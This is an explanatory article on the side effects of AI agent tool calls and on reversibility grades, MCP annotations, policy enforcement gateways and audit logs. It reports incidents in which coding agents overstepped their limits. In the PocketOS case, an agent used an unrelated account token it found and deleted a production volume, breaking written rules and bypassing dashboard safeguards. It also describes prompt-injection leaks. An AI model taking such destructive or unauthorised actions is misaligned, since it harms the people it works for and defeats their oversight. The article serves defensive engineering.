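# Side effects of AI agent actions: policy limits, outcome checks and audit logs

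## Why an agent's action is not like an answer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that other software carries out what the model writes. A person reads a chatbot's reply and decides what to do with it, but an agent's output can delete a file, pay out money or change a customer's record, often before anyone has read it. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled activity. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent, but mistakes in those fields affect people outside the company using the agent.

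### The loop and what it can change

The model receives a task and writes a tool call, which is a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. Separate software, usually called the harness, runs that request. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes the next call or stops. Zhu and Cai (2026) summarise this division of labour in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." When an agent changes a database, for example, the model only writes the text that the harness executes.

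An online shop might have a refund agent that handles 1,000 cases a day. Its five tools let it look up an order, edit a delivery address, issue a refund, email the customer and close an account. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and gets back the price and delivery date. It then issues a refund for that price, gets back a confirmation and emails the customer. Of these three tool calls, the first changed nothing, the second moved money, and the third put a message in an inbox that the shop does not control. With so many cases, nobody on the staff reads every call before it runs.

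External state is everything outside the model and its conversation that an action can change, such as files, databases, accounts and other people's inboxes. A side effect is any change that a tool call makes to external state. The commit is the moment when that change becomes lasting or visible to others. Some systems give users time to review changes before the commit. Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses, lets dashboard users collect changes in a list, such as adding a service or removing a database, and discard the ones they don't want. The commit happens when the user presses "deploy". Email has no such review period unless somebody builds one.

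### Two meanings of "side effect"

Programmers and AI safety researchers use the term "side effect" differently. In programming, an operation has a side effect if it does anything observable besides taking in its arguments and returning a value, whether or not that effect is intended. A function that only calculates the tax on a price has no side effects, but one that writes the tax into an invoice does, even if that is the whole reason for running it.

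In AI safety, "side effect" usually means an effect that nobody wanted, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this use with reinforcement learning, where researchers train agents by reward, and with work from 2019 in which Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for making states of its world unreachable. *Planarian* (2026), on saving and restoring the state in which an agent works, uses the term first for any visible change on the machine and then for harmful accidents, such as deleted files or wrong database entries. It helps to use "side effect" for any change and "unintended side effect" for the unwanted kind.

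The shop cannot forbid all side effects, because a refund is one. It also cannot tell from a tool call alone whether the side effect will be a good one. A refund of 40 euros is right for the customer with the broken lamp but wrong for somebody who never bought a lamp, and the two calls can look alike, including the amount. Somebody has to know what the task was to tell them apart.

### What changes when software executes the output

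The most obvious difference is that an agent can do harm before anyone reads its output. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls a chatbot's failure informational and an agent's failure operational. A user who spots a false statement in a chatbot's reply can correct the model or discard the reply, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. A model with tools may already have altered a record because of the same misunderstanding by the time anyone objects.

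Repeating an action can also cause harm. A user who loses a chatbot's answer to a bad connection can ask again, but if a payment service issues a refund and its confirmation gets lost, an agent can mistake this for a failed call, repeat it and refund the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) criticises much of the earlier research on agents for assuming that a tool's response faithfully reflects what happened, when in deployment a response can go missing, arrive late or contradict the real state of the system. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) scores a run as invalid if it produces a duplicate effect, even if the agent reached the requested state, while a run that safely stops short can count as correct.

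Advice on retries is hard to get right for the same reason. Railway's *Public API* says that developers may repeat reads freely but should repeat a write only after a network error, or after certain error codes where no response came back. But after a network error, the caller can't tell whether the write went through. Railway adds that most of its write operations converge when repeated, and warns against relying on each one happening exactly once. Deleting a volume twice has the same effect as deleting it once, whereas repeating a request to send an email sends a second copy.

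Other people and programs also act on an agent's changes. Once an address change is saved, the warehouse ships to the new address, and correcting the entry afterwards doesn't bring back the parcel. The agent builds on its own changes too. *Designing for Doubt* describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at the second step and relies on it in later steps, until it is working from a series of inferences that build on one another and that no one has checked against the actual system.

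The last difference is that actions can cause harm in combination even when each one is permitted. A support agent may be allowed to look up customers and send email. If it looks up every customer and emails the list to an outside address, it has leaked the customer list without exceeding its permissions. A reviewer who judges calls one by one will miss this. When Anthropic's researchers studied agents that customers had built on the company's public API, they could examine only single tool calls and could not reconstruct how the calls combined.

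The contrast between actions and answers has limits, because answers can also cause harm. *Designing for Doubt* calls a chatbot's errors visible and recoverable, but that is true only of errors the reader notices. A patient who follows wrong advice about a dose can be harmed even though the model only wrote text. A person could have checked the advice first, which matters when asking who might have prevented the harm but does not reduce it. An email sent by an agent is both a side effect and a text that can mislead whoever reads it.

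An action that only reads data can also do harm. It has no side effects in the programmer's sense, but it can expose data to someone who should not see it, and restoring a database does not undo that. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, the group "retrieve and display patient medical records" averaged 4.4, higher than deploying bug fixes to live web applications (3.6) or autonomous cryptocurrency trading (2.2). SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) lists an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user data for two hours, and an agent at GitHub that researchers tricked into leaking the contents of private repositories.

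In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 agent tool calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls and some of the actions may have been simulations. It is also an average over calls, and a single call can be enough to stop a business.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day.

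The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or cloud disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then ran one command, which sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume that held the production data.

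Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. There was no confirmation step. A person deleting the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older API route that deleted it immediately.

The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars at rental offices that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, the payment company, still had them on record and kept billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

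On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that it took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the whole wait was two days. The recovery supersedes reports of permanent loss, such as Techzine's statement that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered.

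So Railway could have restored the data all along, but PocketOS had no way of knowing that. Its customers went a weekend without their records and did repair work because they assumed the records were gone for good.

### Where Crane and Railway differ

Crane and Railway published the same command, so what the agent sent is not in dispute. They disagree about the token and the backups. Both also had reasons to present events in their own favor, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure.

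Crane wrote that he had made the token for one purpose, to add and remove custom domains, and that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes. He went further and claimed that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens by operation, by environment or by resource, so that every token was in effect a master key. Railway's reply came from one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists four levels of access:

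- an account token reaches everything the user owns, in every workspace;
- a workspace token reaches one workspace;
- a project token reaches one project, and can go down to a single environment in it;
- OAuth, a sign-in method for third-party apps, gives an app the permissions that the user approves.

The token in the file was an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

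Crane was wrong about environments, since a version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident already describes project tokens that work in only one environment. He was closer to the truth about operations. A user called mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's forum about read-only access and was told that a token inherits the access of the user behind it. Apart from OAuth, then, the token levels limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A project token for staging would have kept this agent out of production. But custom domains usually belong to the production site, and nothing in Railway's description suggests that a production token made for domain work would have been unable to delete a volume.

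Crane relied on Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the old API route only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. He doesn't say which copy was used to restore the data. Railway was right on the main point, since the data survived. But the recovery is a weaker answer to Crane's complaint, because a customer can hardly plan around a backup that he can neither see nor restore himself.

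The rescue was also more limited than the headlines suggested. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, later asked for the same help after a command inside the database had wiped its tables. The customer was told that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume but not commands run inside an intact database, for which customers need their own backups. If the agent at PocketOS had emptied the tables instead of deleting the volume, Crane might well have been left with his three-month-old copy.

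### Why the rules in the prompt did not bind

PocketOS had written rules telling the agent never to guess, and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane later showed these rules on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. (ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so its conclusions are partly a sales pitch, but the rules file is Crane's own.) When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text quoting the rules and stating that it had broken them. One of the quoted rules concerns git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. A request to a hosting company is not a git command, but it would be odd to read that as permission.

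The wording of the rules probably mattered less than where they were. They were part of the model's input, where they make some outputs more likely and others less likely, but nothing checked the finished command against them. Railway's server received the command, confirmed that the token was valid, and ran the deletion. Zhu and Cai make the general point that a model's ability is separate from its authority, since a model can reason well and have no power to act, and a weak model can hold broad credentials. At PocketOS the authority came from the token, and nothing written in the prompt could limit it. Railway did have its own safeguards, but most of them protected the dashboard that people use, and Abdelwahab admits that the agent bypassed them by calling the API directly.

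It is also hard to find a step that an ordinary permission check would have blocked. Coding agents routinely read project files, run commands and send requests with valid tokens, and it was only the combination of these actions that caused the disaster.

Using a better model has not solved the problem. Crane pointed out that he was already using Anthropic's flagship, and failures have continued with newer models. In July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that the later Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, only part of which could be restored from backups. A year earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions to wait for human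 approval. These anecdotes give no failure rate, but an acceptable rate would have to be very low. If the refund agent broke a rule in one case out of 10,000, a shop handling 1,000 cases a day would see a breach about every ten days.

Many users on X also replied, according to Computing, that user error could be just as much to blame, since PocketOS had given critical work to an AI agent. That seems fair but incomplete. One commenter quoted by ServiceNow suggested keeping production keys away from the model, a control outside the prompt that would have worked however the model behaved. Crane similarly concluded that prompts are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles destructive requests.

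A policy is a set of rules that a machine can check before an agent acts. At PocketOS, a policy could have blocked any volume deletion during a staging task, or any use of a credential that wasn't supplied with the task. Outcome validation happens after the action and compares the external state with the intended result. A staging task should leave production untouched, so a missing production volume would raise an alarm. By then the volume is already gone, so the check can only help recovery start sooner. It would probably have saved little time at PocketOS, because Crane noticed quickly and was writing to Railway's managers within ten minutes.

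An audit log records the process from the first proposed call to the last result. It matters here because the most widely quoted evidence about the agent's motives is its own "confession". ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether that text came from the original session or from a new one he prompted afterwards, and pointed out that a fluent explanation after the fact may have no causal connection with what happened. Zhu and Cai ask for evidence "outside the model's own narrative" for the same reason. Crane also had the session log, which listed the agent's steps in order.

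## Listing what the agent can change and grading each action

Before a team can limit an agent, it has to know what the agent can reach, and a list of the agent's tools is not enough. At PocketOS, the dangerous item was a token in an unrelated file, which would not have appeared on such a list.

### Making the list

The procedure is simple, if tedious:

1. List every tool the agent can call and every credential it can read, including those its task doesn't need.
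2. Next to each, write the external state it could change at its widest: which records, in which environment, and who else uses them.
3. Write down how somebody would put the change right, and who has the access to do it.
4. Grade the action by the answer to step 3.

Most organisations already hold much of this information in their access systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of financial agents into twelve classes and points out that an examiner can check such a list against application permissions, workflow settings and the agent's actual tool calls. The last class covers creating sub-agents and giving credentials to another agent. These actions deserve special attention because they make the rest of the list incomplete. Sub-agents also need a joint entry, since together they can take an action that none of them could take alone.

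The list goes out of date as developers add tools, and newer tools tend to do more. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which the share of usage from tools that directly change external environments rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### The four grades

A read-only action changes nothing outside the model and its conversation. A reversible action makes a change that someone can undo, restoring the earlier state exactly. A compensable action makes a change that someone can offset with a further action but can't fully undo. An irreversible action makes a change that no one can undo or offset.

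*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades an action as reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or person responsible can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A log that shows the old value meets only the first of these three conditions.

Some of these claims were tested on real tools. In SQLite, a small database program, creating a table and then deleting it normally restored the database. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. The leftover table is harmless, but the restoration is no longer exact, so the action counts as compensable.

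Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable only if the effort or expense of repairing its effects is limited and known in advance. They also have a fifth grade, "hard to recover", for actions whose repair needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. A team with four grades has to divide these actions between "compensable" and "irreversible". If a colleague can fix the problem in five minutes, "compensable" seems fair. If nobody can estimate what the repair would take, it is safer to treat the action as irreversible.

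People will disagree about grades. Sufi reviewed a sample of the pair's own draft grades, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. The new grades matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could repair it, so it helps to record those assumptions next to the grade.

### What moves an action up

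Reach, the number of objects an action touches, is the easiest property to overlook because it is specified in the call's arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore grades the call together with its arguments. Renaming a file in the user's own workspace gets a low grade, while deleting emails in bulk gets the highest. A narrow search can rank below a bulk export made with the same tool.

An action also gets a higher grade if outsiders see it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a supplier who acts on an offer that an agent later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier did. Many changes also send notifications as a by-product, and it is less clear how to grade these. Waghmare and Sufi ignore the notifications and grade only the change itself, but they admit that a stricter reviewer would grade higher. The stricter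 reading seems right when people are likely to act on the notification, as they would if an agent cancelled a meeting.

How hard an action is to undo can depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. It then cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. With a flexible fare, the same booking call would have been compensable.

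Finally, an action belongs in the top grade if it destroys a means of recovery, such as backups, version history or the access of the person who would do the restoring. This applies even if the action looks like housekeeping, because it also changes the grades of other actions. Deleting the version history, for example, makes every edit that relied on it irreversible.

These grades don't measure how bad a mistake would be. A wrong refund of 4,000 euros is as compensable as one of 40, but the loss is larger. Waghmare and Sufi keep severity separate from reversibility for this reason, and a column for the largest possible loss is enough to record severity.

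### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Many tools arrive with a rough grade from their developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools, which programs called servers provide. The release current at the end of 2026 dates from 28 July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The schema reference of the Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool:

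| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

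The destructive and idempotent labels apply only to tools that are not read-only. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a client (the program that uses the server) should assume the worst about an unlabeled tool.

Missing annotations are common. Trofimov and Novikov queried the servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and got back 98,291 tools, of which 26% had no annotations. The share is this low because a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one. Without that publisher, it is 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of tools had no annotations in a random sample of servers offering 2,766 tools.

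The labels are called hints because nothing guarantees they are accurate. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges in a blog post on the annotations. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a label it can't trust. The compromise was to keep the labels but tell clients never to base decisions on those from untrusted servers. A wrong label may not be deliberate, since *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that mismatches between a tool's description and its code can come from ordinary documentation drift.

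Even accurate labels don't match the four grades. Overwriting a delivery address is destructive in MCP's sense, but reversible if the shop kept the old address. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could fairly mark it non-destructive, but nobody can take the email back. The warning would have to come from the open-world label. No label covers compensation, reach or cost.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own grades and compared the results with their draft grades. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools. Judged against the draft grades, the translated labels were too cautious for 85 tools and too lenient for 33, including ten that were labeled read-only but had a draft grade of irreversible. Because the draft grades are themselves disputed, we can't infer from these differences how many labels are wrong.

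A correct annotation may still have no effect. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts, the applications in which MCP tools run, and found that 32 had no approval step in a default setup. Annotations are a useful first draft of the list, especially when they come from a server the team runs itself, but somebody has to check them against what the tool does.

### Deriving a grade with POLAR

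Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to make grading more systematic with POLAR, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. Before each proposed change happens, POLAR looks for a way to undo it, and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one.

A person first writes down how each tool affects the objects in the system, such as reservations and their fields, using five types of relation. Each entry carries a weight w between 0 and 1 for the author's confidence in it. The relation determines the score:

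- If another tool exactly reverses the change, the score is w.
- If the tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds, as with changing the bags on an existing reservation, the score is w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another action offsets the change at a loss, such as a fare difference, the score is w × (1 − loss), with the loss also expressed as a number from 0 up to 1.
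- If the action uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate, the score is 0.
- If the effect leaves the system, as an email does, the score is 0.

POLAR combines these entries with a record of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls already made. It works backwards from the latest proposed call, looks for a step that would undo each call, and gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. The cut-off is 0.80. In an invented example, a flight change with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2 would score 0.76, so POLAR would block it.

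Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran six small and mid-sized models, each 150 times in each field, and compared POLAR with adapted versions of two earlier safeguards and with using no safeguard. They measured task reward, or how well the agent did its job.

POLAR raised the average reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. However, the strongest airline agent fell from 0.660 to 0.541, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which are what customers contact a shop for. Grading can identify actions that are hard to undo, but a shop couldn't do business if it refused them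 all.

The airline gains are also weaker evidence for grading than they seem, because refusing almost everything worked about as well as working out what could be undone. In one variant, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses. The airline has none, so the program blocked nearly every change, and the reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments.

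POLAR also does not simulate the full state that an action would produce. It checks its conditions against the current state. The researchers did not run the undo sequences to see whether they worked, and they had no independent labels showing which blocked calls would have done harm. POLAR does give a reason for each refusal that a person can inspect and correct, and its questions are useful for grading tools by hand. Grading by hand is safer if it begins with the irreversible cases. POLAR's authoring guide starts with exact inverses and stops at the first match, so a tool that changes a record and also emails the customer could get too low a grade.

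### Impact penalties, an older approach

Earlier researchers tried to build caution into the agent. Krakovna and colleagues penalized it for making states unreachable, and a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues trains it to return to its starting point and avoid states it can't reliably leave. Both approaches need a researcher who controls the agent's training and usually its environment. A product team typically rents a finished model and can't retrain it. The team also has no usable list of all the states that a payment system and its customers might end up in, but it does have a list of the agent's tools, which a colleague can read and correct in an afternoon.

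### Where a single grade fails

The effects of a general tool depend on the command it is given, so no single grade fits every use. A shell, which runs any command typed into it, can list a folder or erase a disk, and a tool that accepts SQL, the standard database language, can read data or delete it. Waghmare and Sufi start such a tool at the grade of its worst possible effect, lower it only for narrow forms of call that they recognise, and treat anything unfamiliar as irreversible. A query that begins with SELECT, the SQL command for reading, can still call functions that change data, so it isn't enough to search for dangerous words or to allow every SELECT query. Where possible, it is easier to give the agent a few narrow tools. Zhu and Cai point out that a typed call, which names one operation and its arguments, is simpler to check than the same operation carried out through a general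 interface.

The same call can also need different grades depending on its target. Deleting a staging database may take an hour to fix, but deleting the production one can stop the business. At PocketOS the task was in staging but the volume identifier belonged to production, so the grade has to depend on the call's actual target, not the environment the agent is supposed to be working in. The grade can also depend on details such as the browser. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

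Tools that seem read-only can still write or disclose data. During Sufi's review, the AI suggested a read-only grade for a browser search tool and missed an option that saves the results to a file. Fetching a web page sends its address to someone else's server, and an agent can put private data in that address.

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much this matters by applying different rules to recorded agent runs. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that separated reads from writes would have held 18 of those actions for approval. A stricter rule, which also treated web fetches as possible disclosures once the agent had read data, would have held all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have raised the number of approval requests only slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904. The whole improvement came from how the rule treated web reads. Because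 this was a replay, it can't show how the agents or the people approving their actions would have responded.

Tools may be dangerous in combination, as with the support agent that could email out the customer list. The MCP maintainers give the example of a tool that searches email. It becomes much riskier if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages, because an instruction hidden in a page could make the agent leak the emails it finds.

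### Grading the refund agent

Suppose the shop keeps every old delivery address, and that closing an account blocks sign-in at once, emails the customer and deletes the account's data after 30 days. Staff can reopen the account until then, but the agent can't. The five tools then get these grades for a single case:

| Tool | What it can change | Grade | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Nothing, though it shows personal data to the model | Read only | Looking up many customers, or passing the data on |
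| Edit address | Where the parcel goes | Reversible until the warehouse acts on it | Dispatch, after which the shop can only redirect or replace the parcel |
| Issue refund | The shop's money | Compensable | A large amount, or many refunds |
| Email customer | The customer's inbox | Irreversible | Already at the top; more recipients make it worse |
| Close account | The customer's access and, after 30 days, their data | Compensable for 30 days | Many accounts, or nobody noticing in time |

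The refund grade slightly overstates how easily the shop can recover the money. The shop can ask the customer to pay again, but if the customer refuses, the shop absorbs the loss. It can tolerate that for a 40-euro lamp because it knows the most it can lose. Email gets the highest grade, although most of the agent's messages are harmless, because the grade measures how hard an action is to recover from, not how dangerous it is.

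Suppose a customer reports fraud at a delivery address, and the agent closes all 400 accounts that use it. The address turns out to be a public parcel locker. Reopening one account and writing an apology would take a staff member perhaps five minutes, so doing this for all 400 would take more than 33 hours. All 400 customers have also received a message that may lead them to shop elsewhere. Some of them shop only once or twice a year and won't notice the closure until their data is gone. The shop can't say in advance how many, so the harm is no longer limited and known, and the action moves from compensable to irreversible.

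The list has to record whether each tool takes one item per call or many. If an agent closes 400 accounts with a "close account" tool that accepts a list of customers, all 400 appear in a single call and anyone grading it can see the problem. If the tool accepts only one customer at a time, the agent makes 400 calls that each look compensable, and only a running count would show the total.

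## Writing the policy and enforcing it on each tool call

To stop an action rather than just grade it, a team needs a policy and an enforcement point. The enforcement point is the software between the model and its tools that applies the policy to each call.

A policy works as a function that takes the proposed call and its arguments, the user's task, the agent's authority, and the current state of the systems the agent can change. It allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until someone approves it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) requires this function to be pure, meaning it may read the state but never change it. The same inputs then always give the same result, so people can test the rules without running the agent.

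For example, a refund is right only if the customer's complaint justifies it (the task), the agent is allowed to issue refunds (its authority), and the shop hasn't already paid it (the state).

### Five kinds of rule

A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may call and blocks all others. It is the weakest kind of rule because the agent can call a listed tool with any arguments. But it takes minutes to write, and nothing in a customer's email can add a tool to it. It can also vary with the task, so that an agent handling an address change can't call the refund tool.

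Argument limits restrict the values in a call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. The example rule lets only a user called John process refunds, and only refunds of less than $500. The stated requirement was "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. The error does little harm here, but the software that enforces the rule can't detect it because the rule is valid Cedar.

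Some policy conditions depend on stored data, which the enforcement point has to look up. Before allowing a refund, for example, it can check in the shop's database that the order belongs to the customer, that the parcel has arrived and that the refund doesn't exceed the price.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses three operators to express conditions on what the agent has already done. "Previous" means that something was true at the last relevant event, "once" means that it happened at some earlier point, and "since" means that a condition has held continuously from some event onwards. A rule can restrict each operator to one customer, one order or a period of time. For example, the shop could use "once" to require the agent to have looked up an order before refunding that order.

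A quota limits the total that several calls may use. It is the most powerful kind of rule because the decision on each call depends on other calls, including those from other conversations. This dependence also makes quotas the hardest kind of rule to enforce correctly.

For the refund agent, each kind of rule leaves a gap:

| Kind of rule | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The agent may call only its five tools | A refund of any size |
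| Argument limit | No refund above 100 euros | A refund on somebody else's order |
| Stored state | The order belongs to this customer and the parcel has arrived | A refund that the agent issues without looking at the order |
| Earlier steps | The agent looked up this order earlier in the conversation | A long run of refunds, each valid by itself |
| Quota | No more than 200 euros to one customer in 30 days | Refunds spread over many accounts |

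### Ten refunds of 99 euros

Suppose the shop starts with only a limit of 100 euros per refund. One customer reports ten broken lamps, at 99 euros each, in ten separate conversations. The agent issues all ten refunds, 990 euros in total, because each one is within the limit and the rule doesn't add them up.

A cumulative rule does:

refunds to this customer in the last 30 days + this refund ≤ 200 euros

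The first refund brings the total to 99 euros and the second to 198, so both go through. The third would bring it to 297, so the enforcement point holds it for a person to review. This seems better than refusing it, because a customer may really have received a crate of broken lamps. If nobody approves more refunds, the shop loses at most 198 euros instead of 990.

The total has to come from the shop's payment records, because the model may not see the other nine conversations and the customer may lie about them. The shop also has to decide what counts as one customer. Somebody with five accounts could still collect 990 euros, so the shop might add a limit per payment card or a limit on all refunds in a day.

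### The enforcement point and the agent's credentials

A rule protects the shop only if every call has to pass it. AWS puts the check at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools that runs outside the agent's code. A developer can then change the prompt or the model without changing what the agent may do.

However, the gateway can check only the calls that reach it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no action can have an outside effect without passing its check, and Sankar and colleagues make a similar assumption. The team that deploys an agent has to make the assumption true. At PocketOS, a stray token gave the agent a way around the safeguards.

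The usual way to close such routes is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its work requires. In the shop, the enforcement point would hold the key to the payment service and never give it to the agent. The key should allow refunds of existing payments but not transfers to new accounts, so a mistake in the policy does less damage. The order lookup should return only the orders of the customer in the current conversation. The machine that runs the agent should have no network access except to the model and the enforcement point, since otherwise the agent could use any password it finds as a second route.

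The agent also must not be able to rewrite the rules. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) let the agent propose calls but not change the policy, register data or issue approvals. Their prototype enforces these limits inside a single Python process, and they warn that the barrier doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. For an agent that writes and runs its own programs, enforcement should therefore run in a separate process, preferably on a separate machine.

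General tools such as a shell are hard to check even when the enforcement point is in the right place. In one test, Sankar and colleagues had their system refuse every call whose effect it couldn't determine. Of the 5,792 calls it refused for this reason, 2,728 were shell commands.

Where possible, the check should be ordinary code. *NOMOS* (2026) compares a fixed-rule check with a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change. The model-based check made simulated airline conversations take 74% longer on average and added 347 model calls over 250 conversations. The fixed rules needed no model calls and took microseconds.

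### Where the facts come from

Fixed rules can allow or block the wrong tool calls if the facts they use are wrong. *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and what the user wrote, never from the model's statements. For example, the gate ignores a statement by the model that the customer has confirmed.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system along these lines for customer service. It keeps a ledger, a structured record of what the agent has looked up, such as users, orders and reservations. Only a successful read call can add to the ledger, so after changing an order, the agent has to look it up again before the ledger shows the change. The system copies the ledger into the prompt at every turn. Before each write, it checks the call against rules about the ledger's contents, then allows the call, returns it to the model with an explanation of the broken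 rule, or blocks it.

In one test, a simulated airline customer demanded a refund for a basic economy ticket and said that "no" was not an acceptable answer. The airline allows a cancellation only if the ticket is business class, the booking is no more than 24 hours old, the customer has insurance, or the airline cancelled a flight. The agent had this rule in its prompt. It looked up the booking, which was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance, and still proposed to cancel it. The gate compared the booking with the rule and blocked the call.

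Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 such rules: 12 for a shop, 10 for an airline, 6 for a telecoms company and none for a telehealth service. They ran 298 simulated tasks four times each, with and without the system. For the three models they tested in all four fields, the average share of successful runs rose by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose by 5.6 to 8.3 points. Success also rose in telehealth, where the gate had no rules to enforce, from 15–20% to 25–29%. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the model an orderly record rather than from refusing bad calls.

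The ledger contains only what the agent has read, so it can be incomplete or out of date. A missing record blocks a call only if a rule explicitly requires evidence. For refunds, it would be safer to refuse whenever a necessary fact is missing.

An agent may need facts that aren't stored in a database field, such as whether an email address came from the user's request or from a web page it has just read. ActGov describes each proposed call by a fixed set of records, each with a short list of possible values. Ordinary software fills in what it can, such as whether the tool sends data out. A language model fills in only the records that depend on language, by picking from the list. Simple logic then combines these records into further ones.

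Three layers of rules about the records determine the verdict. The lowest layer restricts each task to the tools and resources it needs. The second prohibits certain actions in every task, such as sending data out because of text that an attacker planted. The third sets conditions for doubtful cases, such as when it isn't clear which account a call refers to.

Because the records have a finite number of combinations, a solver called Z3 can check the policy against all of them before anyone deploys it. Zhang and colleagues write down safety requirements and have Z3 search for a record r and a verdict v that satisfy

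Policy(r, v) and not Safe(r, v).

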